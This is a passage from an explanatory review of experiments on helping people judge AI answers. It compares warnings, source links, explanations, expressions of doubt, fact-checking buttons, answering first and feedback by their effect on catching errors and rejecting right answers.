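In the first two experiments, warned participants caught more errors with almost no rise in false alarms. The researchers recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could be due to chance. Only "20% wrong" clearly beat saying nothing, and only in the second half of the pictures shown with advice.

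In the third experiment, the warning made no clear difference while the AI was on. Participants who never had the AI were right on 96% of the pictures it mislabelled for the others. They made about two mistakes each over all 60 pictures, compared with about four for warned participants with the AI. More than 80% of the people with the AI said they had noticed errors. They estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%, but still followed about a third of its wrong advice.

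The researchers also argue that the warning kept people from copying the AI's mistakes after the AI was switched off. Of the pictures the AI had got wrong, warned participants then misjudged 15%, unwarned participants 24%, and participants who never had the AI 6%. This is weak evidence, because the difference between the warned and unwarned groups could be due to chance.

A warning can also work for one task and fail for another. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University study in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students who read the warning about summaries were more likely to check them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked that work. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics,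 and some blamed the time limit. The article reports how often students checked, but not how many errors they caught.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw prepared AI answers, half of which were right. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both an explanation and links. The last column of the table assumes the same catch and false alarm rates for an AI that is right 95% of the time.

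| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Final answers right, as tested | Final answers right, with a 95%-accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| With explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| With sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| With both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Without sources, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions on which people in a pilot study did worse than guessing.

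The best version depends on how often the AI is right. People caught the most errors when shown sources alone, but they rejected fewer right answers when an explanation was added. If these rates stay the same, showing both leads to more right answers than showing sources alone once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. Someone who mainly wants to catch a rare, serious error might still prefer sources alone.

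Participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were still right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and poor ones could do harm, as when physicians gave up right answers because a citation seemed to support the AI.

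Three of the AI's 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions. In one, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at about half. Participants caught 30.3% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% of those with a consistent one. No right answer contained a contradiction, so a false alarm rate can't be calculated, and three questions are too few to generalize from. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions, though they didn't test this.

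People read evidence much more when it is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict of true or false and two documents that could be opened with a click. Sixty-four percent of people opened both documents for every claim. Participants declined to use 64% of the wrong verdicts and 27% of the right ones, a much wider gap than in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

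The documents may have helped, but every group could open them, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. The alternative to using a verdict was "do more research", which participants could choose without having found an error. They had also been told to treat the documents as reasonably reliable and couldn't see who had published them. Some treated statistics as a sign of quality.

Some participants also saw a written explanation of the AI's verdict. Of these, 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without an explanation, but the explanation made no clear difference to how many wrong or right verdicts participants used.

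### Expressions of doubt

A general warning applies equally to every answer, but an AI can express more doubt about some answers than others. This helps only if the answers it expresses more doubt about are more often wrong.

Warren and colleagues showed people a certainty percentage with each verdict. People used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. But the researchers had made wrong verdicts equally common at both levels, so the percentage couldn't help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose instead that an AI gave low certainty to 80% of its wrong verdicts and 20% of its right ones. If people reacted in the same way, they would use about 50% of the wrong verdicts and 59% of the right ones.

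Another group read explanations of why the AI was uncertain, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. Some participants found these confusing. The group used the AI's wrong verdicts slightly less often than people with no explanation (32% vs. 36%), but also used its right ones slightly less often (71% vs. 73%). Both differences could be due to chance.

Warren and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. In their review of earlier work, Kim and colleagues report that only some ways of highlighting uncertain passages or adding words of doubt helped. The aid that improved doctors' diagnostic scores included colour-coded accuracy ratings, but those scores combine cases with right and wrong advice.

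### A button for checking facts

In *Chat but Verify*, a preregistered experiment by Liao and Sundar, 477 people asked a health chatbot a question and got false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. One group saw only a small icon warning of possible errors. A second group could click a button to see whether evidence supported the reply, a third had to click it to continue, and a fourth had no such aid.

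McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that an icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with the option to check did so. People also believed the false information more when the chatbot was chattier.

People who chose to click may already have had doubts, so comparing them with people who didn't click could exaggerate the button's effect. Requiring a click avoids this problem. A bigger limitation is that the chatbot was always wrong, so a button that made people distrust every reply would have done just as well in this test.

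Some people don't check AI answers even when they have a way to do so. Yazan (2026) found that people still relied on a chatbot when they could also search the web. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer. Some checked everything, while others trusted the chatbot by default. Those who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Because people chose how to check, this doesn't show that a second AI is the better tool.

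### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing because it makes people think the question through. The best-known experiments, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, date from 2021, before ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues count cognitive forcing among the approaches that have worked better than simply explaining the AI's advice. They also cite a 2026 study by Jain and others in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

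People who have their own answer can compare it with the AI's, but this helps little if both answers are wrong, as happened with some physicians in the dermatology study.

### How help can spread the AI's mistakes

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported on two aids that show people the AI's ideas before they answer. In their study, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. Three people answered each question without help, and three more answered it with each aid. The questions covered subjects such as cultural facts, whether an AI was lying, and whether a plan for a robot was dangerous.

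With the first checking aid, Claude Sonnet listed up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The list was in random order and didn't show how confident Sonnet was, so that people would have to compare the answers for themselves.

The second aid used Gemini to divide the question into smaller tasks. Gemini answered each task several times and used agreement between its answers as a sign of confidence. It filled in the high-confidence answers, which people could edit, and left the remaining tasks to them. It then either divided the unsolved tasks further or combined all the answers into a final one for the person to review.

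The table shows how often the three raters' majority answer was right. The shares of questions, and the accuracy figures for questions the AI got right, were calculated from the published totals.

| | Share of questions | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of answers: all questions | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet right | 65% | 76% | 84% |
| Sonnet wrong | 35% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller tasks: all questions | 100% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
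| Gemini right | 63% | 78% | 89% |
| Gemini wrong | 37% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The overall averages barely moved because large gains and losses cancelled out. Per 100 questions, the list of answers added about 4.8 right answers where Sonnet was right and removed 5.6 right answers where it was wrong. The smaller tasks added 7.3 and removed 5.3. The gains came on questions where anyone could have been right by copying the AI's answer, while the losses came where a human reviewer is most useful.

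False alarms fell too, because people agreed with the AI more whether it was right or wrong. But the catch rate fell further, so the gap between the two rates shrank from 13 points to 4 with the list, and from 14 to 11 with the smaller tasks.

Some details suggest why. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of those who picked from the list chose the right one on a set of questions about lying, and 16% did on a set about people's preferences. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller tasks, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own.

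The effects varied greatly by subject. Both aids raised accuracy by over 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness, while the list lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. On dangerous robot plans, where a missed error would matter most, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the list and to 84.9% with the smaller tasks.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected the judgements in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to the aids at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Group sizes also varied, with only 11 people judging the robot plans without help compared with 43 who had the smaller tasks. Each aid used a different AI, so differences in the results could come from the aid, the AI or both.

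The researchers also sorted the questions by whether the AI got them right or wrong using different AI answers from the ones people saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the AI could search the web when the researchers tested it alone but not when it was helping people, which might explain part of the large drop on factual questions. The general pattern is still plausible, since explanations also lowered both the catch rate and the false alarm rate in Kim and colleagues' randomised experiment.

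### Learning whether the answer was right

All these aids are meant to help people while they are judging an answer. Feedback could improve later judgements by showing people when they were wrong to accept or reject an answer.

Immediate feedback has produced the most promising result. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they had both immediate feedback and payment for accuracy. But immediate feedback is less useful when it doesn't show whether a judgment was right. For example, doctors who saw at once whether each patient recovered still overrated a useless drug.

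Even harsh feedback may not change habits if it arrives late. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that a filing cited an invented case, promised not to repeat the mistake, and then cited more cases that didn't exist. A database of court decisions on AI errors has more than 1,400 entries, but it doesn't measure how often such feedback works, because lawyers who stop making these errors don't appear in it again.

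Participants in the cell-picture experiments got feedback on their answers only during practice. In the first experiment, those who had read nothing about errors followed more of the AI's wrong advice in the second half of the advised pictures than in the first half. In the third experiment, both groups with AI did the same. Experience without feedback seems to have made these participants less careful.

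These studies differ in too many ways to show how much the timing of feedback matters. A direct test would give all participants the same AI errors and vary only the timing of the feedback.

### Feedback on how people use the AI

Feedback can also describe how someone has been using the AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested this in August 2026 with 704 people practising fractions, most of them with an AI assistant. The assistant gave general guidance unless someone asked for more. After each problem, some participants read a short note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice next time. Other participants earned fewer points for a right answer if they had asked for more help. One group had both the notes and this scoring rule, and another had neither.

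The notes roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer. On a later test without AI, participants who had read the notes solved about 66% of the problems, those who had the assistant without the notes solved 60%, and those who had practised without AI solved 65%. The notes therefore mainly seem to have prevented a loss of practice. The points made no clear difference to either result.

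The experiment doesn't show whether the notes help people catch an AI's errors, because the researchers built the assistant to give correct answers. Everyone also saw the right solution after each practice problem. People who practise more may later catch more errors, since knowing a subject helps, but that would need a separate test.

### Ranking the aids

The table ranks the aids by the strength of the evidence that they improve judgement. Random assignment and results for both right and wrong answers count most. Warnings have had the most tests of this kind, but they rank third because the last experiment found no clear effect.

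| Aid | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Links to good sources | 22% → 32% | 33% → 27% | One randomised experiment with hard trivia |
| 2. Immediate feedback with payment | 20% → 42% | Slightly fewer | One randomised experiment, which can't separate the two |
| 3. Warnings | Up 3 to 16 points | Up 2 points at most | Three randomised experiments with mixed results |
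| 4. Expressions of doubt | More, if doubt is a sign of error | Fewer, if doubt is a sign of error | People respond to doubt, but the benefit depends on the AI |
| 5. Answering first | More, in older tests | Unclear | Mostly from before chatbots |
| 6. A fact-checking button | Less trust among people who clicked | Not tested | One experiment with only false information |
| 7. Explanations alone | 22% → 17% | 33% → 22% | One randomised experiment, in which people accepted more of everything |
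| 8. Lists of answers or smaller tasks | 37% → 21%, 36% → 22% | 24% → 16%, 22% → 11% | One large observational study, in which people copied more of the AI's mistakes |
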